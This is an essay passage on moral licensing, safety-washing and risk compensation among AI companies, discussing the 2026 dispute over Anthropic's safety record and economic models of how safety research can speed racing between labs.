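Disclosure made the guessers more sceptical, but it also led advisers to inflate their suggestions by another $4, and the guesses ended up higher. Cain and colleagues gave two explanations. One was moral licensing, as advisers felt free to exaggerate once the guessers had fair warning. Advisers also had a strategic reason to exaggerate, which was to make up for the scepticism they expected. Their follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), examined both explanations.

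Later experiments have had mixed results on how often this happens. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that feedback, penalties and social norms seem to soften the bad effects in some studies. They doubt this carries over to medicine, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Competition may help more. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars to study advisers who had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Customers can leave an AI company they distrust, but many of the people who would suffer in an AI catastrophe were never its customers and don't have that option.

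*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who bought the shares anyway accepted the danger only for themselves, though managers might feel that it has been accepted. The warning is also little evidence of anyone's conscience, because American securities rules require companies to list the serious risks they face. Unlike the coin-jar disclosures, it concerns a danger rather than a hidden motive.

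### Kinds of safety-washing

Safety-washing takes its name from greenwashing, in which companies make their products or practices look better for the environment than they are. The classic example is the hotel bathroom card asking guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment, when reuse also lowers the hotel's laundry bill. *Beware safety-washing*, an essay on an online forum, describes a similar practice called humanewashing, in which meat and egg producers put pictures of rustic farms on their packaging without changing how they treat the animals.

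People working on AI ethics were using the word "safety-washing" by 2018. It spread in 2022 among people worried about AI causing human extinction. One of their early targets was a startup that described its work, training AI models to operate every kind of software, as the "safest path to general intelligence".

The word covers three different practices:

- **False claims.** A company says that it ran a safety test when it didn't. This is the equivalent of the trees in Hungary that nobody planted for the Vatican, and an auditor can catch it.
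- **True claims about work that does little for safety.** *Beware safety-washing* mentions companies that set up a safety team and show it off to journalists but give it little power, or that say "safety" when they mean politeness. Here the facts are right and the label is wrong.
- **True claims about real safety work that draw attention away from acceleration.** Chevron owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and reportedly spent far more on advertising it than on running it. The preserve exists and the butterflies benefit. An AI company could do the same by publishing excellent safety research in the week it releases a much more powerful model.

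Only the last practice needs no deception, and it is where safety-washing overlaps with licensing. It counts as safety-washing if it leads observers to think the company as a whole is safer than it is. But observers might fully understand the risks and still judge the company less harshly because it does more for safety than its rivals. That is licensing without safety-washing, and an audit can't prevent it, since every claim would pass.

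A commenter on the essay thought that something like this had already happened, and that the safety teams at Google and OpenAI had "far too placated" the people most worried about AI. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) describes why such people might be unusually lenient. It compares relations between safety researchers and the people building more capable AI to an imagined world where oil companies and Greenpeace belong to one "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties.

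Anthropic faces a version of the complaint about labels. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, argues in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company has always focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as chatbot errors. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. Someone who thinks catastrophe is the main danger would approve of the company's focus, so part of the disagreement about safety-washing is about which risks matter.

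### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether researchers were mislabelling progress in general capability as safety progress. They took the scores of dozens of models on general benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), such as those for reasoning and knowledge, and found the single combination of scores that best accounted for the differences between models. This gave each model one number for its general capability. They then checked how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with that number.

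Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed model scale. A company could therefore train a larger model, do no safety work, and report better safety scores. The scores still matter, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer to consult. But as with many of the Indian wind farms, the improvement would have happened anyway, so nobody should credit it to safety work. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers favour measures that don't simply rise with scale.

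The models in that study are now several generations old, and the correlations could differ for today's models and tests. Outside assessors now also consider how companies behave, not just how their models score on tests. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and moved Meta up from sixth to fourth. They also noted that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had gradually reversed their earlier bans on military uses of their models. Mistral, whose customers can download and modify its models, objected that the index penalises companies that leave safety controls to the customer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

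Better paperwork might improve a company's grade for conduct, but a bigger training run wouldn't. Even a company that deserves a good grade can use it to win leniency for moving faster.

### The dispute over Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The Center's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, is one of Ren's co-authors on the benchmark study. The signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include campaigners for a pause in AI development and the founder of a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible.

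Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the organisers' three charges:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing more powerful models, by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.
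- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The dropped commitments matter most for licensing, because they had limited what the company's good reputation could excuse. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks, whatever its rivals did. The argument against such promises is that a company that pauses alone falls behind and does little to reduce the overall risk. That spring, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

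The lobbying charge is partly about a draft federal bill by Anthropic that leaked in October. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, judged it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and objected that it would override much state law. His *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted.

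Hendrycks warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This describes moral credentials rather than deception, because the people he has in mind believe what they say. Nate Soares, another signatory, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely has an even greater duty to change those circumstances. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a company that is winning the race shouldn't decide how fast it goes, however sincere Amodei is.

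#### Anthropic's reasons

Amodei's defence rests on what he calls the Race to the Top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he argues that a careful company can make the whole industry safer, because rivals copy its methods and compete for the people it attracts. When recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also accelerates the field.

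Amodei also wants laws that would bind Anthropic. He proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under his proposal, states could go further in most areas, and complying with the law wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz strongly agreed with the last two points, which answer part of his complaint about the leaked draft. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

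Anthropic has taken some safety steps without waiting for a law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (getting the model to behave as intended). It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable successors. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

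#### Two lists

In October Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine things that he thought contradicted Anthropic's image, including $500 billion of computing deals, the dropped commitments and the leaked bill. Amodei answered with his own list, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. Amodei's list included support for a California AI safety law, strict safeguards against biological weapons and the delay of a model called Mythos. He wrote that the costly things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year "far outweigh" Calvin's list.

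This looks like moral bookkeeping. Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine items better, including the bill, but said its overall record was good, which resembles moral credits. He described the computing deals and three similar items as ordinary business. This resembles moral credentials, because it denies that there was anything to make up for. But anyone who judges a company by its total effect would also weigh the good against the bad. The exchange illustrates how someone might use good deeds as a licence, but it doesn't show that the list of good deeds made any of the nine items more likely.

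The dispute also fits the hypocrisy pattern. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave three other companies failing grades, yet the signatories singled out Anthropic because, they said, it alone portrays itself as an AI safety company. Its record had made many of them allies, but it counted against the company once they decided that racing towards self-improving AI was plainly reckless. The approaching share sale and Anthropic's position near the front of the race would also have made it an obvious target.

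Investors seem to have reacted differently, since Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day. Its rapid revenue growth alone could have attracted them, so the investment doesn't show that its safety record reassured them.

### Telling a licence from a strategy

A company that praises safety while building quickly could be showing moral licensing or following a sincere strategy. Both can be true of the same people, since someone confident of his motives may examine his decisions less closely. So even if Amodei means what he writes, Anthropic's safety work could still be making it bolder.

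It is easier to ask whether the strategy could work. Suppose Anthropic's acceleration does H units of harm and leads rivals to do k more for each one, while its safety work prevents b units and leads rivals to prevent m more for each one. Then

net harm = H(1 + k) − b(1 + m)

Suppose H = 100 and b = 60. If Anthropic follows its rivals, k and m might both be 0.5, and net harm is 150 − 90 = 60. If it leads, both should rise. With k = 1 and m = 2, net harm falls to 200 − 180 = 20, and Amodei is right to want to lead. With k = 1 and m = 1, it rises to 80. Mowshowitz mainly objects that b is too small, because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so copying them doesn't help much. He likes that recruits spread Anthropic's practices and thinks this usually does good, though he worries a little that some candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would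 mislead rivals about how much recruits care about it. In a long critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) nonetheless grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Researchers could check m by recording when each company adopted a practice and whether it had recently lost recruits over it. Evidence of licensing would have to come from how Anthropic's decisions change after its good deeds:

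- **What happens after a sacrifice.** If the six-week delay is part of a strategy, the next safety review should be as strict as the last one. If it licenses, the company should accept weaker evidence on the next model or make up the lost time by cutting corners elsewhere. The size of the sacrifice doesn't settle this. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to spend on safety when it matters most, so a six-week delay could be very expensive. But on the credits account, a larger sacrifice earns a larger licence.
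- **Whether anything would make the company stop.** Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A strategist should be able to name test results that would persuade him. The abandoned commitments came closer to doing so than this general promise does.
- **Support for limits once they are real.** Babu (2018), in *How we use good deeds to justify immoral behaviour*, describes a study in which people who expected to give blood or help a fundraiser were more likely to prefer a white job candidate to a Black one. Calling for a speed limit could work the same way, because it costs nothing until a legislature acts. Anthropic's lobbying on a bill that would slow its own next model would be better evidence than an essay.

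The audience's side is easier to test. Researchers could describe a company that releases a model after a worrying safety test, and give some readers a safety record for the company and others a neutral history. They could also vary whether the release is debatable or plainly breaks the company's own rules. If Effron and Monin's pattern holds, the safety record should make readers more lenient only toward the debatable release. The study would need about 350 people in each of the four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the record's effects on judgments of the two releases. Investors and officials would be more informative participants than students.

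### How donations add to the reputation

A company's reputation for safety can attract staff and investors who donate to safety, and their donations can strengthen that reputation. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of its responsible practices. When such people give large sums to AI safety, outsiders may take the gifts as evidence about the company, reasoning that people this generous wouldn't work somewhere reckless. That could bring in more recruits and investors, help the company grow, and raise the value of the donors' shares, which would increase their next gifts. This can happen even if each gift does good and nobody lies. Licensing seems strongest when other people are watching, so publicity for the gifts may also increase licensing in the donors themselves.

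The money could also soften criticism, since safety donors often fund the organisations best able to judge an AI company's safety. So far it hasn't silenced critics. Many of the statement's signatories run AI safety organisations, and they broke with Anthropic just as its staff were about to become some of the field's largest donors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

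Staff know more than outsiders about how a company works, so gifts and slogans should influence them less, and some staff do stop excusing their employer. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, was resigning because he thought both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. On the day of the listing he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters.

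But resignations also change who is left to object. Suppose 20 of a team's 100 members are uneasy about its work. If half of them leave, the uneasy share falls from 20 percent to 11 percent, and the team becomes more lenient without anyone changing their mind. Donating might keep some uneasy people in their jobs. That would make the company more cautious if they still speak up in release decisions, but less cautious if giving has made them feel they have already done their part. Companies could find out which happens by comparing how often donors and non-donors with similar jobs and worries object to a release.

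## How real safety progress can lead to faster and riskier AI development

A safety donation can also encourage faster AI development by making AI safer. Suppose the engineer's money pays for research that halves the chance that a given AI system causes a disaster. Her company could then release its planned system at half the original risk, or a more capable one at the original risk. Choosing the more capable system would be risk compensation, which doesn't require anyone to excuse anything or feel less guilty. Most of the evidence about risk compensation comes from research on cars.

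### Safer cars and faster drivers

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, dual brakes, padded instrument panels, stronger windscreens and energy-absorbing steering columns, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, looked for the lives these rules had saved. His research assistant compared the actual number of deaths with an estimate of how many there would have been without the rules. The assistant couldn't find any benefit, Peltzman recalls in an interview (Peltzman and Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*). Peltzman concluded that drivers had responded to safer cars by taking more risks.

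*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) describes Peltzman's claim that safety rules protected people inside cars, but that extra deaths among people outside them cancelled the gain. A seat belt protects the driver but not a pedestrian the driver hits. A safety measure at an AI company could work the same way if it protected the company and its customers from an accident but left everyone else exposed.

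Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers took some extra risks, but that the engineering improvements saved far more lives than were lost to that risk-taking. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no sign of offsetting. According to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, most tests have found that drivers compensate to some degree, but those tests relied on aggregate figures. Such figures can't show whether the people who got safer cars were the ones who drove worse.

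The effect looks largest in motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* covers Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimates that safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more strongly to changes that made an accident easier to survive. AI companies seem closer to racing drivers, who may win by going slightly faster, than to commuters, who would only get to work a minute earlier.

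### One lab and no rivals

The economist Philip Trammell set out a simple model of the same problem for AI in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024). People outside a lab do an amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. Its payoff is

payoff = (C + k) × exp(−C/S)

The second factor is the probability that the system does not cause an existential catastrophe. It starts at 1 when C is zero and falls as C rises, but more slowly if people have done more safety work. The first factor is what the lab gains if no catastrophe occurs. A catastrophe counts as zero, so k is the value the lab places on a world without advanced AI, and a positive k means that the lab would lose something in a catastrophe.

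A little more capability raises the first factor by a proportion of 1/(C + k) and lowers the second by a proportion of 1/S. The lab does best where the two are equal, at

C = S − k

as long as S is larger than k. If it isn't, the lab builds nothing, because even a modest system is too dangerous to be worth it. Putting this choice back into the formula gives a survival probability of exp(k/S − 1).

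The table uses k = 0.5. The right-hand columns also cap capability at 1.5, a limit that might come from the state of the technology or from what customers will pay for.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen | Survival | Capability chosen under the ceiling | Survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 47% | 1.5 | 47% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 42% | 1.5 | 69% |
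| 15 | 14.5 | 38% | 1.5 | 90% |

Survival falls at first because the lab increases its capability by more than the extra safety can offset. When S doubles from 1 to 2, each unit of capability becomes half as dangerous. Doubling capability would therefore keep survival at 61 percent, but the lab triples it. At S = 1, the existing world made up half of what the lab stood to lose, which held the lab back. At higher levels of capability, the existing world is a smaller share of the stakes, so it holds the lab back less.

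If k = 0, a lab sees no difference between a world without AI and a catastrophe, and the chance of survival is 37 percent however much safety work people do. If k is negative, safety work raises that chance, but never above 37 percent. Safety work lowers the chance of survival only when k is positive, meaning that the lab prefers the world as it is to a catastrophe. Even so, these labs are always safer than the others at the same S.

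Once the lab reaches the ceiling, it gains nothing by taking more risk, so all further safety work goes toward improving the chance of survival. Trammell compares this to aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements led more people to fly, which increased the number of accidents. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers gain very little from a more reckless flight.

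In the terms used for carbon offsets, the step from S = 1 to S = 2 produces a rebound of almost 180 percent. If the lab had kept its capability at 0.5, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 39 to 22 percent. Instead, it rose to 53 percent.

The lab's choice makes sense by its own standards, since its payoff rises from 0.61 to 0.94. But for someone outside the lab who gets the same benefit from AI and values the existing world ten times as much (k = 5), the payoff falls from 3.34 to 3.07. A commenter on Trammell's post doubted that labs and AI safety researchers differ in this way, arguing that many of the researchers want advanced AI as much as the labs do and mainly disagree with them about the danger. If so, a lab that speeds up would often be doing what those researchers want, except where it underestimates the risk.

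The result doesn't depend on this exact formula. It holds whenever safety work lets a lab increase capability proportionally at the same risk. The assumption that capability is unlimited matters much more. Trammell expects compensation to be only partial in most cases, because real activities have limits and people take time to respond. Drivers, for example, take years to notice that their cars have become safer, and fewer of them die in the meantime.

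The model also leaves out the lab's own safety work. A lab that expects donors to pay for safety research might spend less on it, which Trammell treats as a separate effect called crowding out. Donations could then change nothing even if the lab did not take more risks.

### Several labs in a race

Competition gives a lab another reason to use safety progress to speed up development. Modeling Cooperation built an online tool for exploring a model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe. Its announcement, *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, describes a scenario in which researchers find a way to make AI systems much easier to align and share it with every company. Each company can use the breakthrough to build a safer system or a more powerful one, and any company that only builds a safer one risks losing to a rival. A few years later, the systems on sale may be as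 dangerous as before.

Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a breakthrough would raise total risk in practice. In the model, that happens only if the breakthrough carries over to every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. But most of the breakthrough's benefit can be lost under much weaker conditions.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states and finds that if neither is deploying the riskiest version of a technology, making that version safer does less good than expected, or does harm. Suppose two rivals can each release a cautious model with a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, or a bold one, and neither will release the bold one while its risk is above 20 percent. If the bold model's risk is 25 percent, both release the cautious one, and the chance of a disaster is about 4 percent.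 If research then cuts the bold model's risk to 15 percent, both release it to avoid losing to the other, and the chance of a disaster rises to about 28 percent. The bold model's risk would have to fall to 2 percent to bring the chance of a disaster back to about 4 percent.

#### Two kinds of safety progress

Whether safety progress speeds up a race may depend on what kind of progress it is. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to advance while a safe level of capability also rises steadily. Going beyond the safe level exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. Let g be the speed at which the safe level rises, as a share of a firm's top speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress, and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. If the danger beyond the safe level is a constant λ,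 then

- racing is the only stable pattern when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β);
- pacing, in which both firms keep to the safe level, is the only stable one when λ is above (1 − g)α;
- either can persist in between.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At λ = 1.2 the firms pace, never passing the safe level, so they run no risk of disaster. Research that cuts λ to 0.4 by making overshooting less deadly would start a race. But if the research also raises g to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2 and the firms go back to pacing, because a firm that can safely advance at nine tenths of its top speed gains little by breaking away.

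So making accidents more survivable can be dangerous, while helping the safe level rise faster means firms give up less by holding back. Most AI safety research probably does some of both. The model also assumes that firms care only about profit, but the people who run AI companies presumably want to avoid dying in a catastrophe.

#### Helping the careful lab

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that divide computing power between performance and safety. In the model, a very large subsidy to one lab makes a disaster unlikely, because that lab can stay ahead and still be safe. A small subsidy typically reduces risk if it goes to a lab that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals, but often increases risk if the lab is only somewhat more serious. Investors such as Tallinn could therefore increase risk even by backing the most careful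 company.

#### How much safety work does in a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the risk when three labs race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Racing takes them 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. If a common rule held all three to the speed that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1 percent. If every lab instead raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance would fall from 75 to only 53.6 percent.

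Gan took the 75 percent assumption from a published scenario, and many of the other inputs are guesses too. Safety work doesn't backfire in Gan's model. Doing five times as much removes slightly less than half of the accumulated danger, which is worthwhile, but a slower pace removes much more.

#### People in a simulated race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies race over several rounds and the company in front takes a prize. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, but each unsafe choice makes it more likely to lose everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that in a similar race, people's unsafe choices depended on their position and not on how high the risk was.

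This is evidence against risk compensation. If people take the same chances whether the risk is high or low, making an activity safer doesn't make them bolder, so the full safety gain remains. But in the game described above, a failure harms only the company that took the risk, whereas a failed AI release could harm everyone. The players also had no shareholders or safety staff to answer to.

### Whether labs are holding back

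Risk compensation can occur only if labs are already holding back out of caution. Another commenter on Trammell's post called this "meaningful restraint" and doubted in 2024 that it existed. If labs are already going as fast as they can, better safety research can't make them go faster, so the research is purely beneficial. Trammell agreed that safety concerns weren't holding labs back much at the time, but he expected this to change once they could build systems with enormous benefits and serious dangers.

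By late 2026, access to the most capable models was limited. In November, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 lacks those safeguards, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply to use it. If Anthropic were unconcerned about safety, it could presumably have sold the unguarded version to everyone.

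The same release shows how safety work can relax restraint. The safeguards appear to have allowed Anthropic to sell the model widely, so whoever developed them helped make its deployment wider as well as safer. That may still be a good trade. If the safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous uses, total misuse rises only if they let Anthropic reach more than 100 times as many equally dangerous users. The general public probably includes more people with bad intentions than a list of vetted applicants, which would lower that threshold. Safeguards against misuse also do nothing about other dangers of wide deployment, such as loss of control or pressure on rivals to release something similar.

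Companies show much less sign of restraint in how fast they train new models. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks and its 14-day wait before using a new model for research are real sacrifices in a close race. But in Gan's model, the common rule would add 51 months. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan expects it not to slow the race.

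The objection is therefore stronger for training than for release. Developers show little restraint in training for now, so research on controlling very capable systems can't undo much of it. They show more restraint in releasing products, which research on product safeguards could undo.

Critics who think AI companies are reckless have the most reason to support technical safety research, since reckless companies are already doing as much as they can. Modeling Cooperation reached the same conclusion about companies at the limit of what they can build. Critics who think the companies are fairly careful should worry more that safety progress could make them less careful.

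#### Restraint that labs would like to have

Safety progress might also remove a reason for future restraint. In January 2026 Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that each firm wants to stop if the other does when the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, but prefers to continue whatever the other does when the risk is low.

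Good safety research could move companies from the first situation to the second. If the research cut the danger to almost nothing, that would be fine. But if it only cut the danger from very high to moderately high, companies might lose their shared interest in an agreement that would have prevented more harm than the research did. For example, a new alignment technique might persuade executives, and perhaps governments, that a pause was no longer worthwhile.

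The commenter who doubted that labs were restrained also thought that much technical safety research encourages restraint, even as it makes systems safer, because it helps people agree on how dangerous AI is. That agreement matters because one developer who thinks the risk is low can press ahead while all the others wait.

### Which safety donations invite the least extra risk

Donors can use Trammell's model to compare things they might fund. The table starts from the lab with k = 0.5 and S = 1, under the ceiling of 1.5.

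| What the donation achieves | Capability the lab chooses | Survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 61% |
| Research halves the danger of every system | 1.5 | 47% |
| Research halves the danger of systems up to 0.5, and going further adds as much danger as before | 0.5 | 78% |
| A law caps capability at 0.25 | 0.25 | 78% |
| The same law, and research halves the danger of every system | 0.25 | 88% |

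These numbers can't be used as a forecast, but they show why the same piece of research may do harm by itself and good under a legal limit. A limit makes the research more valuable because the lab can't respond to the extra safety by building more capable systems. A donor can therefore consistently fund both technical research and campaigns for limits.

**Policy limits** prevent compensation only if they apply to the activity that would otherwise grow. An audit of safety practices, for example, doesn't stop a company from training a larger model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Weak rules for the specialist alone can backfire, while suitable standards for both can make the product safer and better than it would be without regulation. Voluntary limits are the least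 certain to work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is little evidence of their long-term effectiveness, and careful firms may lose customers to less careful ones.

Evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, work by changing what a lab believes. Suppose the lab in the example thinks people have done twice as much safety work as they have. It chooses the maximum capability of 1.5, and survival is only 22 percent. An evaluation that corrects the mistake raises survival to 61 percent. Doubling the real safety work while leaving the lab overconfident would raise it to 47 percent.

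But an accurate evaluation can also lower the chance of survival by reassuring a lab that was too pessimistic. A lab with S = 2 that believes S = 1 chooses a capability of 0.5, and the chance of survival is 78 percent. If the lab learns from an accurate evaluation that S = 2, it chooses 1.5, and the chance of survival drops to 47 percent. Evaluations are therefore most useful where labs are overconfident, as many people who work on AI safety think they are. They are less useful as a certificate that a company can show before it releases its next model.

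Publishing results that rank rivals can lower or raise risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states compete less when they learn there is a large gap between them, but may drastically cut safety to win when they learn they are close. Publishing the information usually reduces risk overall, but not when a small lead is almost enough to win. But Fudenberg and Koh found that firms struggle to coordinate their pace when each can hide its newest models for long, because one can build a large lead before the other notices. These results are a reason to fund tests of how dangerous models are and ways of checking what companies are training, over public league tables of capability.

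**Techniques that make models usable** invite the most risk compensation, because companies often can't sell a system until the problems these techniques address are solved. Trammell's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. By making models more reliable, it may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* similarly argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn general AI systems into products. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that work inside these companies could be the best step for some people.

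Extra risk-taking should offset less of the benefit from some kinds of technical research. Trammell recommends work that makes the systems labs were already about to release much safer, without doing the same for the more capable ones they are holding back. He also favours measures that labs will take a long time to exploit, and ones that seem less effective than they are. A false impression of safety increases the danger, because the lab takes more risk without any real protection. However, labs may already be doing the research their next release needs, in which case a donor who funded it would only replace their spending. Trammell mentions this as a reason to work on the most capable systems anyway.

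A donor can roughly predict how a company will respond to safety research by asking what it would do without the research. If it would release the system anyway, the research makes that release safer. If it is waiting for the research, as Anthropic seems to have waited for safeguards before selling Fable to everyone, the donor also has to count the harm from the earlier release.
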